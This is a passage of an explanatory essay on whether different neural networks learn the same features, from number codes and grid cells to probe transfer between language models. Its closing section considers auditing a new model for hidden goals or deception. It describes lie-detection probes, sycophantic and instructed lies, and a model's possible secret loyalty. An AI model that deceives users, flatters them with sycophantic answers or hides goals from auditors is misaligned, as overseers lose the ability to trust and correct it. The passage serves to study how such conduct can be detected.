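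For the months, let C(d) be the association between months d apart, going the shorter way round the year. To test whether a wave is one of M's patterns, multiply M by the wave cos(2πkm/12), where m is the month and k is the number of cycles per year. For each month, this adds up the wave's values at all 12 months, weighted by C. Months equally far before and after m have the same weight, and their two values add up to

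2 · cos(2πkm/12) · cos(2πkd/12).

The first cosine is the original wave, and the second depends only on the distance. The result is therefore the same wave multiplied by a constant,

s(k) = Σ C(d) · cos(2πkd/12), summed over all 12 months.

The same holds for the sine, so each k from 1 to 5 gives a circle whose radius is proportional to the square root of s(k). At k = 6, the cosine only alternates between two values.

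As an illustration, suppose the association halves with every month of distance, so that C is 1, ½, ¼ and so on down to 1/64 for months half a year apart. The strengths are then:

| Cycles per year | Period in months | Strength s(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.33 |

The slowest wave is the strongest, so the months form a circle when plotted along the two main directions. The faster waves bend this circle into additional dimensions.

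In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) checked the assumption on 17 million words of Wikipedia. The distance between months alone explained 87% of the variation in their associations. In the embeddings, neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart on the main circle, where the theory predicts 30, and 66 degrees apart on the next one, where it predicts 60. The average similarity between predicted and actual positions was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the months.

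Karkada and colleagues erased all associations between months from their data, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in the right order around a circle. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", so a month's associations with other words still reflect the time of year. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

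Storan and colleagues extend the theory to other symmetries. If a group of operations leaves the associations unchanged, the embeddings are made up of that group's basic matrix representations, which Chughtai and colleagues also found in networks trained on rearrangements. For shifts around a circle, these representations are waves. For the major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales, where the operations move all chords up or down or swap major with minor, the theory predicts two interleaved circles. The predicted and actual positions had an average similarity of 0.98. For stars and other celestial objects, the theory predicts positions on a sphere. The average similarity there was only 0.55, but the text in that test came from just four astronomy books.

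### What the data explanation covers

The code for months has a period of 12 because the months form a cycle. Whole numbers form an open sequence, which produces waves whose lengths depend on the sequence's total range, like the ripples in Claude's character-counting code. For the number code to have a period of 10, numbers that are 10 apart would have to be used more similarly in text than numbers that are 9 or 11 apart. This is plausible because decimal text contains round numbers and prices ending in 9, but Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on times and places, not numbers.

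Fu and colleagues' model trained on randomly redrawn numbers provides an indirect test. Redrawing removes all association between numbers and their surroundings, so M is zero apart from chance variation and the theory predicts no structure. As predicted, the last digits were unreadable, but the spikes remained. They came from how common each word is, which the theory divides out. The theory can therefore help explain readable residues in models trained on text, but the spikes can have a simpler cause.

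Karkada and colleagues suggest that grid cells could arise similarly in an animal that learns to predict its next position from its past paths. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman had already proposed a version of this idea, in which grid cells are the main patterns in a table of how likely the animal is to move from each place to every other. If those chances depend only on distance, the patterns are waves. Dorrell and Whittington think this model matches real grid cells poorly. The model's modules contain only two cells each, and many cells have bands or shapeless patches instead of a lattice. Clean grids appear only if the animal wanders without direction, while real grids depend much less on how it moves.

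The movement and data explanations both lead to waves for the same mathematical reason. Shifting a wave changes only its phase, so waves are the natural building blocks of anything that works the same way at every position. In the movement explanation, this is the rule for updating the code, and in the data explanation, it is the table of associations. Sorscher and colleagues' navigation networks are another example, because the similarity between their target place cells depends only on distance. Finding waves in two systems is therefore weak evidence that the waves have the same cause.

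### Cycles as a way to generalize

In a preprint, He and Wu propose that brains need cycles to apply a rule to inputs longer than any they have met. A network trained on strings of up to 40 symbols might store each symbol under its position. Its training then doesn't determine what it should do at position 41, which it has never met. He and Wu call a quantity like position a coordinate, and they prove that any learner that relies on one has a "twin" that behaves identically on everything in training but differently on some longer input.

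The proposed alternative is a learner that only checks whether two things are the same, a match called a coincidence. To reverse a string, it moves a counter forward with each symbol it receives. It then moves the counter back one step at a time, each time retrieving the symbol it received when the counter last had that value. It never uses the value itself, so a long string creates no situation that doesn't also occur in short strings.

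The counter has to meet four conditions:

- It has a finite number of states.
- Every move can be undone.
- The order of moves doesn't matter.
- Repeating one basic move eventually visits every state.

Only a cycle meets all four conditions. A reversible move that visits all L states must return to the start after L moves, and every other move must then equal a fixed number of repetitions of that move. By the Chinese remainder theorem, several short cycles whose lengths have no common factors can replace the long one. In He and Wu's account, these short cycles correspond to grid modules, and place cells correspond to detectors that fire when several modules reach a particular combination of phases.

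He and Wu trained a system on strings of up to five symbols, and it reversed a string of a million symbols after they gave it larger cycles. This shows that cycles support generalization. But He and Wu built the cycles in and trained only the part that controls them, so the experiments don't show that learning produces cycles, or that the brain has them because they help it generalize. Generalization also explains only why the memory is cyclic. The reason for having several cycles instead of one is that it saves neurons, which is the capacity argument again.

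The proposal fits the number code less well, because the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 share factors and because language models also represent size directly, which is a coordinate in He and Wu's sense. Designers can choose periods that share no factors. He and Wu cite a transformer whose position code rotates with periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13. It copies strings of up to 5,005 symbols, the product of the four periods.

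### The two codes compared

The table sets the properties of the two codes side by side and shows which explanations account for them.

| Property | Numbers in language models | Grid cells | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the periods | Decimal notation | The animal's brain | Data for numbers; none predicts the spacings in centimetres |
| Relation between periods | 2, 5 and 10 all divide 100 | Each spacing roughly 1.4 to 1.7 times the last, though this is disputed | Data for numbers; capacity, or movement with distinct positions, for grid cells |
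| Dimensions | One | Two on a floor; no regular lattice in three | Movement and data both allow one or two; movement wrongly predicts a lattice in three |
| Nonnegative activity | Not required of embeddings | Required of firing rates | Movement with this constraint gives lattices; data gives plain waves |
| Update by movement | Addition can rotate the circles, but models also use other rules | Activity shifts across the module as the animal moves | Movement for both, but not as the only cause for numbers |
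| Carrier of magnitude | A straight direction and the slow period-100 circle | The combination of modules, or place cells that decode it | Capacity for grid cells; no single explanation for numbers |

The first two rows are evidence against a common cause. The periods of the number code change with the number base, whereas a rat's grid spacings stay much the same in a new room or in the dark. If saving units determined the number code, periods without common factors, such as 7, 11 and 13, would be a far better choice. The overlapping periods could still help to catch errors, since an even-or-odd signal would conflict with a last digit that had wrongly changed from 7 to 8, but this possible benefit is not evidence of why the periods are there.

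The row on dimensions reflects only mathematics that the two codes share. A number has one circle for each period because numbers lie on a line, and a grid module has three waves at 60 degrees to one another because a floor is two-dimensional. The codes do really differ in that grid cells' activity can't be negative, which forces them to add waves together into separate bumps, while an embedding can hold a cosine and a sine as they are.

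The codes also differ in how they represent magnitude. A linear probe can estimate a number's size from the helix, but no weighted sum of grid-cell activity gives the distance between two places more than a firing field's width apart. Fiete and colleagues give an example with periods of 17, 18 and 19. The phases (16, 16, 16) and (16, 17, 18) are almost the same but stand for positions 16 and 5,813.

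Updating by movement is the best candidate for a common cause of both codes. Adding 3 to a number and walking 3 steps are both shifts, and in a code made of waves, the same rule can make a given shift from any starting point. In models trained only on sums, Fu and colleagues found readable cycles when the task required the model to wrap round at 1,000. Addition cannot be the whole cause in models trained on text, because last digits were still partly readable in the transformer that never saw two numbers together, and so never saw a sum. For grid cells, by contrast, Dorrell and Whittington found no theory without path integration that produces modules of cells that share one lattice, shifted from cell to cell.

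## Evidence that different networks learn the same features

Comparing number codes with grid cells is one test of a broader claim, the universality hypothesis. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated it in *Zoom In*, an essay on the inner workings of image networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They use "feature" to mean a direction in a layer's activity that corresponds to some property of the input, and "circuit" to mean a set of features and the weights that connect them.

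One of their main examples was the curve detector, a unit that responds to curved edges at one orientation. They found curve detectors in four image networks of different designs, and some of the same simple features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal and warned that two different features, such as a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies, can be highly correlated.

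### Strong and weak forms

In the strongest form of the hypothesis, every network learns the same features and circuits, and researchers could list them in what Olah and colleagues call a "periodic table of visual features". In a weaker form, each network learns some features from a shared family of possible ones. If the hypothesis is mostly false, researchers have to study each important model from scratch.

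Small networks that learn modular addition fit the weak form, because they all use waves but the frequencies change with the random seed. Language models look closer to the strong form for the last digit, which probes can read in every pretrained model that Fu and colleagues tested. This does not hold for other residues, such as those modulo 7.

Whether two networks learn the same features also depends on what one compares. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, distinguish the function a network computes, the steps it takes, the information in its activity, and what its individual components do. Two networks could match on the first three even if no neuron in one had a counterpart in the other.

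### Neurons that recur across seeds

Gurnee and colleagues measured agreement between individual neurons. They took five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed and ran 100 million tokens of text through each. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other models whose activity correlated best with it. With tens of thousands of candidates, some will match fairly well by chance, so they repeated the search after mixing the neurons of each layer at random. The score for a neuron is its excess correlation:

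excess = average over the other models of (best real match − best match after mixing).

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if the average correlation with its best matches was more than 0.5 above that for the mixed neurons. For example, a neuron whose best matches average 0.8 passes if the mixed neurons reach only 0.2. By this standard, 1.23% of neurons were universal in GPT2-medium, 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues chose models with the same design and data because these conditions are the most favourable for finding universal neurons, so the percentages are a rough upper limit for similar models that differ in more than their seed.

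Most of the universal neurons have a clear function. Some respond to a particular letter, one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and one responds to medical text. Another lowers the probability of every whole number from 1700 to 2050, which usually stand for years. This neuron covers a range of values and has no obvious period, like the neuron for 150 to 180 that Nikankin and colleagues found.

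Gurnee and colleagues found that a universal neuron's best match in the most similar model was, on average, only 0.105 stronger than its best match in the least similar model. If each network drew its neurons at random from a shared family, the gap should be larger, because a given neuron would match well in some models and badly in the rest. At the level of single neurons, these networks seem to share a small set of neurons, while most of their neurons have no close counterparts in the other networks.

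In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five GPT-2 Small models through training. They scored each pair of models separately, using 5 million tokens. The table shows the percentage of universal neurons at three points in training for three cut-offs.

| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
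| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

The share of neurons that count as universal depends far more on the cut-off than on the amount of training. Gurnee and colleagues admit that no principle fixes the cut-off, so the figure of about 5% reflects a convention as much as it reflects the networks. The membership of the group is more stable, as over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one point were still universal at the next.

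Switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions much more than switching off the others, especially in the first layer. Nandan and colleagues report that removing all the other neurons had little effect. That is hard to believe, because it would mean the models predict almost as well with only about 5% of their neurons. By contrast, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that models in Google's Gemma 3 family need between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons on each token to keep their loss within 2.9% of normal.

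Two networks can share a code even if few of their neurons match. Suppose each network uses two neurons to place the ten possible last digits on the same circle. In one network, the neurons follow the cosine and sine of the digit's angle. In the other, they follow the same waves shifted by 45 degrees. A probe can read the last digit equally well from both networks, but the best correlation between neurons across the two is only 0.71. The correlation falls further if the neurons also carry other features.

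### Whether neurons are the right unit

Matching neurons across networks makes sense only if each neuron represents a definite feature, and for years most researchers thought that few did. Olah and colleagues described a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They attributed such mixed responses to superposition, in which a network spreads each feature over many neurons so that it can represent more features. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders to separate the features before comparing them. According to Nandan and colleagues, Lan and others reported in 2025 that features extracted this way align significantly across language models. Significant alignment means more alignment than chance would produce, so many features could still have no counterpart in another model.

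Several studies in 2026 returned to studying neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders provide. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function when positive and negative activity are counted separately. Cammarata also withdrew the example of superposition that he and Olah had found, which appeared in *Zoom In*. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presents neurons as sparse, easy to describe and predictable.

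Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts: text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about who wrote the last of the four Gospels.

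Excess correlation compares only when neurons are active, so two neurons that both raise the probability of "John", but in different contexts, would fail this test of universality. Gurnee and colleagues also examined neurons' outputs and found families of neurons that raise or lower the probability of a set of related tokens, such as single-digit numbers.

Neurons can have clear roles within each model without having the same roles in every model. Cammarata trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller versions respond to broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. If 4% of pictures show cars and 1% show sports cars, a neuron that is on for every car and a neuron that is on only for sports cars have a correlation of 0.49, which is below the cut-off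 of 0.5 even before any subtraction for chance.

inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons on each token, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest, so most of the neurons it needs can't be matched one-to-one with those the smallest needs.

Neurons are easier to match when one model is a further-trained copy of another. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron of a model with the same neuron after extra training, and found that the extra training reuses functions the neurons already had. This similarity comes from the models' shared starting point, so it is little evidence about models trained separately.

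### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. Fu and colleagues summarise it as the claim that representations in different models, including models trained on different kinds of data, are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's theory that visible things are imperfect copies of unchanging forms. The hypothesis concerns the overall arrangement of a network's activity, so it could be true even if no neuron in one network matched a neuron in another.

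Huh and colleagues measured convergence by kernel alignment. A kernel is a table of how similar a network's activity is for every pair of inputs, and alignment measures how well two such tables agree. One common version, centred kernel alignment, is

alignment = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where X and Y hold the two networks' activity for the same inputs, with the averages removed. The bars stand for the overall size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

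Scores of this kind can be high even when one network lacks a feature that matters. Suppose one network represents a number's size with a variance of 9 and, in a separate direction, its parity with a variance of 1. A second network represents only size, also with a variance of 9. If size and parity are uncorrelated, the alignment is 81 / (√82 × 9), or 0.99 out of 1, although the second network cannot distinguish odd numbers from even ones. Fu and colleagues raise a related concern about number codes, which is that models with similar representations of a concept can still differ fundamentally in what they can do with it.

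Cheng, Liu and colleagues (*Plato's Key*, 2026) used an intervention instead of the similarity score. They gave one language model, the recipient, a prompt such as "The capital of Germany is". They then took the activity of another model, the donor, at the word "France", converted it, and inserted it in place of the recipient's activity at "Germany". The transfer had worked if the recipient answered "Paris".

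The conversion was

z_B = μ_B + s · R(z_A − μ_A),

where z_A is the donor's activity, μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average activity, s is a single scaling factor, and R is a rotation, which may include a reflection. Cheng and colleagues calculated R directly from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models knew, then tested it on subjects they had held out. A rotation keeps all angles and relative distances intact, so it can work only if the two models arrange these subjects in much the same shape.

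They tested 20 pairs from 12 models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The median transfer accuracy was 41%, compared with 55% when they inserted the recipient's own activity for "France" and at most 2.2% for controls such as random rotations. More flexible conversions seldom helped. Ridge regression, which can also stretch and skew the activity, was significantly better in one pair and worse in 11.

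Two further results suggest that the models share a common format. Rotating from model A to B and then to C kept a median of 99% of the direct rotation's accuracy, and a rotation between just 256 dimensions of each model kept 74%. Cheng and colleagues also inserted donor activity for facts that the recipient stored but failed to recall, and this recovered 18% of them.

These results rely on paired examples, because the researchers knew which donor activity and which recipient activity stood for France. They also tried Wasserstein Procrustes, which looks for a rotation without knowing the pairing. It did significantly worse in 16 of the 20 model pairs and about as well in the other four. The shape alone may be enough to line up some models, but knowing the pairing usually helps.

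This is much better evidence than a high similarity score, because the recipient's later layers had to use the other model's activity. It does not show that the models have the same neurons, because a rotation mixes neurons freely. Transfer accuracy can therefore be close to the recipient's own even though so few neurons are universal. Although a rotation is a simple kind of conversion, one between spaces of 4,096 dimensions has over eight million adjustable values.

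The result is too narrow to confirm the hypothesis, although Trask (2026) treats it as confirmation in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*. The experiment tested recall of facts such as capitals and authors in models trained on text, whereas the hypothesis also covers images and other kinds of data. Fu and colleagues' LSTM is a counterexample to any unconditional version of the hypothesis, because it learned from the same text as a transformer but its number embeddings had no readable residues. An equivalent transfer test for numbers would insert one model's activity for 37 into another model as it computes a sum and check whether the answer changes by the right amount.

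### Why agreement between models is not independent evidence

The main objection to universality is that the models being compared learn from overlapping web text, split numbers into tokens in similar ways, and are mostly transformers. Fu and colleagues themselves attribute the shared periods to shared data and tokenization.

A language model might represent numbers with a period of 10 because any efficient learner would, or only because its training text is decimal. Both explanations predict the same period in other models trained on decimal text, so finding it in ten more would not favour either. Changing the suspected cause can help distinguish them. When Fu and colleagues changed the number base, the residues that could be read out changed too.

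Cheng and colleagues' figures allow a rough check on another shared factor, the developer. Models from one family typically share a tokenizer and much of their training recipe. Averaging the published results by family gives:

| Donor and recipient | Pairs | Transfer from donor | Recipient's own activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 9 | 42% | 57% |
| Different families | 11 | 40% | 54% |

In both rows, the transfer reaches about 73 to 74% of what the recipient achieves with its own activity. Whether the networks belong to the same family seems to make almost no difference, so a shared tokenizer is unlikely to be the main reason for the agreement. Similar training text is still a good candidate, because any large collection of text links France with Paris.

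A larger comparison of image models has the same limitation. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) broke down the similarities between objects in 162 models into a small set of dimensions and counted how often each one reappeared. Differences in design, training goal, data, size and performance did not explain which dimensions were universal. Universal dimensions were easier to interpret and depended more on what an image shows.

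This weakens the idea that universal features come from one popular design or dataset. But the analysis could not detect the effect of a factor that all 162 models share, because such a factor cannot explain differences between them. For instance, if nearly all the training pictures are photographs of things people found worth photographing, every model learns from that same biased selection.

Networks that differ only in their random seed provide the least independent evidence. Gurnee and colleagues call a change of seed the smallest change one can make. The low agreement they found is more informative than high agreement would have been, because it counts against the strong form of the claim that different networks learn the same features, even when everything except the seed is equal.

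### Why agreement with a brain would count for more

A brain has no tokenizer, did not learn from a web crawl and has a very different structure from a transformer. If a brain and an artificial network share a feature, far fewer common causes could explain the match. Olah and colleagues wrote that if artificial networks predicted an unknown feature that researchers then found in biology, this would be "extremely strong evidence for the universality hypothesis". Their candidate was the high-low frequency detector, which responds to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. It helps image networks find the edges of objects against a blurred background.

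Grid cells in navigation networks are weaker evidence, because researchers already knew about the lattice and could adjust the networks until it appeared.

Hebart provides more independent support. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects, and which objects people judge to be similar. The macaques had not been taught the categories that people use to label photographs. However, as the example of band cells and grid cells showed, better prediction does not establish that the brain has the same individual features.

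Similarities between language models and people are weaker evidence that different networks learn the same features than similarities between language models and monkeys, because people wrote the models' training text. If people and a model both treat March and April as similar, the model may simply have learned how people write about them.

The decimal system is the clearest case of a shared source. People invented it, children learn it at school, and language models learn it from text. If an experiment found a period of 10 in human parietal cortex, the brain and the language model would both have taken that period from the same notation rather than discovering it separately. The result would still be interesting for a narrower reason, because a learner could store the ten last digits as unrelated labels. Finding a cycle in both would suggest that very different learners represent the same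 notation in the same way.

People who count in twenties would provide a sharper test. If the brain's periods follow the notation, as Fu and colleagues propose for language models, these people should have periods of 4, 5 and 20, because 20 splits into 4 × 5. If they still had a period of 10 even though 10 had no place of its own in their number system, that would suggest another cause.

Rats don't learn from human text, so text can't explain why their grid cells resemble language models. But the two are alike only in using a set of cycles, which several different causes can produce.

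### Predicting features from their causes

Universality can still be useful even if the independence objection is right. If shared data cause two models to have the same feature, then anyone who knows the data can predict the feature in a third model. The claim to test would then be that networks trained under specified conditions learn a certain feature.

Karkada and colleagues come closest to predictions of this kind. They found the circle of months that their theory predicts not only in simple word embeddings but also in large text-embedding models and inside large language models. When the association between months falls off exponentially with distance, the radius of the circle with n cycles per year is approximately proportional to

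√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where σ is the distance over which the association falls by a factor of about 2.7, measured in half-years. The whole series of circles then depends on this one number. If σ is 0.5, or three months, the circle with two cycles per year should have 56% of the radius of the main one, and the circle with three cycles should have 39%. A researcher could estimate σ from text alone and calculate these ratios before looking at a model.

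The same theory explains why linear probes can recover the latitude and longitude of cities, as long as words for nearby places occur together more often. It therefore predicts which concepts should form closed circles, open curves or maps. It does not require the models to have the same developer or design.

Such a prediction is more reliable when the researcher knows more of the cause. Knowing that the text was decimal was enough to predict the Fourier spikes in Fu and colleagues' networks, but not the readable residues. For a network that adds modulo 113, even a researcher who knows the task and the design completely cannot predict the frequencies, because they vary with the random seed. Researchers can therefore use shared causes to predict periods and overall shape much better than particular neurons or circuits.

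## What shared codes can and cannot do for auditing an unfamiliar model

An auditor who receives a new language model usually wants to know whether it has hidden goals or deceives its users, not how it represents the number 37. Number codes still matter to an audit, because they are the best-documented case of different models learning the same thing. The argument for applying findings from known models to a new one runs as follows:

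1. Periodic number codes recur across known language models.
2. The new model learned under the same pressures.
3. So it has the same code.
4. So tools that read the code in known models will read it in the new one.
5. The same holds for features that matter to safety, such as honesty and goals.

### From known models to a new one

Number codes do recur across models. The closest measurement is in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), which compared the embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. For every pair of models, the similarities between number tokens matched more closely than the similarities between random word pieces. The models also shared their 63 strongest frequencies. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest count with perfect agreement, but chance would not produce agreement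 on nearly that many.

All of these models have one token for each number from 0 to 999, so they are weak evidence about a model that splits numbers differently. Fu and colleagues' training experiments showed that changing the tokenizer or architecture can remove the readable residues. An auditor can inspect the tokenizer and architecture of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. But the training text is often secret, so the auditor can only partly check whether the new model "learned under the same pressures".

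The claim that known tools will read the code could mean that the same method for building a probe works again, or that a finished probe works in a model it was never fitted to. Štefánik and colleagues provide evidence for the first reading. They fitted a new probe for each model, and most probes recovered the exact number over 90% of the time. Fitting a new probe is easy for numbers because the auditor knows which number is in each prompt and can generate as many labelled examples as needed. It is harder for lies because nobody has a comparable supply of labelled lies from a new model.

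The method's success also depends on the data used to train the probes. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on artificial sums did badly on numbers in ordinary text, while probes trained on ordinary text worked on both.

### Carrying a finished probe into another model

Without labels, the auditor has to import a probe from a model where labels exist. The usual method is to run the same ordinary text through both models and use regression to fit a map from the activity of model A, h_A, to that of model B, h_B:

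h_B ≈ M h_A + b.

This takes no examples of the feature itself. A steering direction, which researchers add to a model's activity to push it towards some concept, converts to B when multiplied by M. A probe w needs a second map in the opposite direction, h_A ≈ R h_B + c, because it gives a score to activity:

w · h_A ≈ w · (R h_B + c) = (Rᵀw) · h_B + a constant.

So the probe for model B is Rᵀw.

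Transferring probes and steering directions between models works fairly well within a family. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, transferred probes from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. The transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Steering was less consistent. Directions that make Gemma-2-2B answer in another language worked in Gemma-2-9B for some languages and hardly at all for others. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, also steered large models with directions from small ones.

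An unfamiliar model is more likely to come from a different family. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested all six ordered pairs of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. In the table, 100% means an imported probe or direction works as well as the receiving model's own, and 0% means the probe does no better than guessing or the direction has no effect.

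| Concept | Imported probe | Imported steering direction |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and sentiment | 81–91% | 44–93% |
| "I don't know the answer" | 89–96% | 30–79% |

The probes look somewhat better here than they should, because scores near the maximum leave little room for differences. On a scale that corrects for this, imported probes for truthfulness and sentiment keep 65 to 79%, which still beats steering in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fitted the test material less well than the neutral text, which may explain part of the loss in steering.

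This is the best evidence that an auditor could import a safety-related probe. But the truthfulness probe classified answers the researchers supplied, so the result shows that the receiving model represents whether an answer is true. It doesn't show that the probe can detect when the model is lying, which is what an auditor needs to know.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested lying more directly. A probe trained on one small model detected lies in two other model families with an average AUC of 0.933. (The AUC is the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing.) The AUC fell to 0.821 when the method of inducing lies also changed. I put little weight on the higher figure because the lie prompts shared a template that asked the model to play a fiction game, and the probe may have detected the game. Adding the probe's direction to an honest model's activity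 produced no coherent lie in eight attempts.

### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor receives an open-weight model that has a token for each digit and uses layers that keep a running summary of the text instead of attention. The model reliably adds two-digit numbers, and the auditor wants to know whether it uses the familiar periodic code to do so.

The auditor records a middle layer's activity at the last digit of each number from 0 to 999 and takes the Fourier transform. The embeddings can't be used for this because there are only ten digit tokens, and a period of 10 can't repeat within ten values. A spike at period 10 is almost guaranteed, even in a copy of the model with random weights, because all numbers ending in the same digit have the same last token. A spike at period 100 is more interesting because it depends on the tens digit, which is in an earlier token.

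Probing for a number's residue modulo 10 is a weak test, because that residue depends only on the last digit. Residues modulo 100 are a better test, and residues modulo 7 are a harder one because they depend on every digit. Failing the test for 7 need not indicate a defect, since Llama-3-8B fails it and still adds well.

The auditor has probably recorded the model's activations for each number in many sentences. If sentences with 37 are in both the training and the test data, a probe can learn to recognise 37 and memorise its label. To check for this, the auditor can run a shuffled control, which gives each number a random label and retrains the probe. If the probe still scores well, it is memorising labels, and the auditor can prevent this by holding out whole numbers instead of sentences. The auditor can then run the probe with the real labels on the copy of the model with random weights,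 to see how much of the score comes from the model's training.

**Causal intervention.** The auditor fits a helix to some of the numbers, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did. While the model works out 37 + 5, the auditor replaces the activity at the 7 with the point that the helix predicts for 64. There are three likely results:

- The answer is 69, so the model took the whole number from the inserted point.
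- The answer is 39, so it took the last digit from the inserted point but still had the old tens digit, probably from the running summary.
- The answer is still 42, so the change had no effect.

A random change of the same size, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order, should not produce 69 or 39.

The auditor now checks the account against the model's behaviour by using it to predict something new. If the period-10 circle carries the last digit, erasing the circle should produce answers of about the right size with the wrong last digit. The auditor should also try subtraction, longer numbers and numbers written as words.

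| Stage | What a pass supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | The activity varies at this period, as even raw counts of numbers do | The residue is probably not readable at this place in the model |
| Probe | The residue is readable here | It is in another layer, in a nonlinear form, or absent |
| Controls | Training produced the readable residue | The probe's score was an artefact |
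| Intervention | The model uses the code for this task and range | The code is unused, or the model has another copy |
| Behaviour | The account predicts new cases | The account is incomplete, whatever the earlier results |

The behavioural check is still needed after a good probe result, as Štefánik and colleagues show. In one of their tests, the model got only 5.9% of division problems right. When it was wrong, a probe on at least one layer could recover the correct answer in 94.4% of cases. Trying every layer gives the probe many chances to succeed, but an auditor who relied on it would still have badly misjudged the model's outputs.

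If a model passes every stage, an auditor can conclude that it uses this code to add numbers in the tested range. Other operations, even multiplication, would need a new test, since the helix explained GPT-J's multiplication much less well than its addition.

### Whether honesty and goals have a predictable structure

Number codes are predictable because decimal notation repeats and adding a fixed amount works the same way everywhere. The closest equivalent for truth is negation, since adding "not" to a true statement makes it false and adding a second "not" makes it true again.

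If the symmetry theory of Karkada and colleagues carries over to negation, features should either stay the same or change sign when a statement is negated. This is a far weaker prediction than a series of circles with known relative sizes. Truth and the presence of the word "not" both change sign under negation, so a sign change doesn't show which of the two a feature represents. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists negation, writing style and the probability of the text among the things that truth and deception probes have picked up by mistake. It also notes that a probe can be nearly perfect on the kind of data it was trained on and worse than guessing elsewhere.

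In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) measured how far such probes generalise in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one type of truth, such as facts, logic or events in fiction, worked well on the others. They almost entirely failed on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to agree with the user (AUC of about 0.55). They also failed when the user had asked for false statements. A probe trained on these requested falsehoods had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths, meaning it usually ranked false statements as more truthful than true ones.

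A probe trained on all the types of lie at once did well on all of them, so some general direction exists. But to find it this way, an auditor needs examples of every type, including the ones the new model might tell. Ying and colleagues could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer to a new type of lie from the angle between that probe and one trained on the new type, if they measured the angle ignoring directions in which the activity barely varies. To make this prediction, an auditor would also need a probe for the new type.

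The structure also depends on post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Two models could therefore learn from the same text and still differ in the feature an auditor cares about.

A probe's accuracy can also depend on which layer it reads. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), one probe trained on instructed deception was right about spontaneous deception 50% of the time in layers 20 and 25, no better than guessing, and 87% of the time in layer 35. Without labelled spontaneous lies, an auditor would not know to choose layer 35.

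Goals are a harder case, because I know of no symmetry from which to predict how a model represents them. An auditor can use convergence to learn what models have in common, but a secret loyalty is dangerous because other models lack it. The concepts involved in that loyalty may still be shared. A model that secretly favours one country presumably represents that country much as other models do, and an auditor who finds the feature active in unexpected contexts would have reason to investigate.

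### Audits with a known answer

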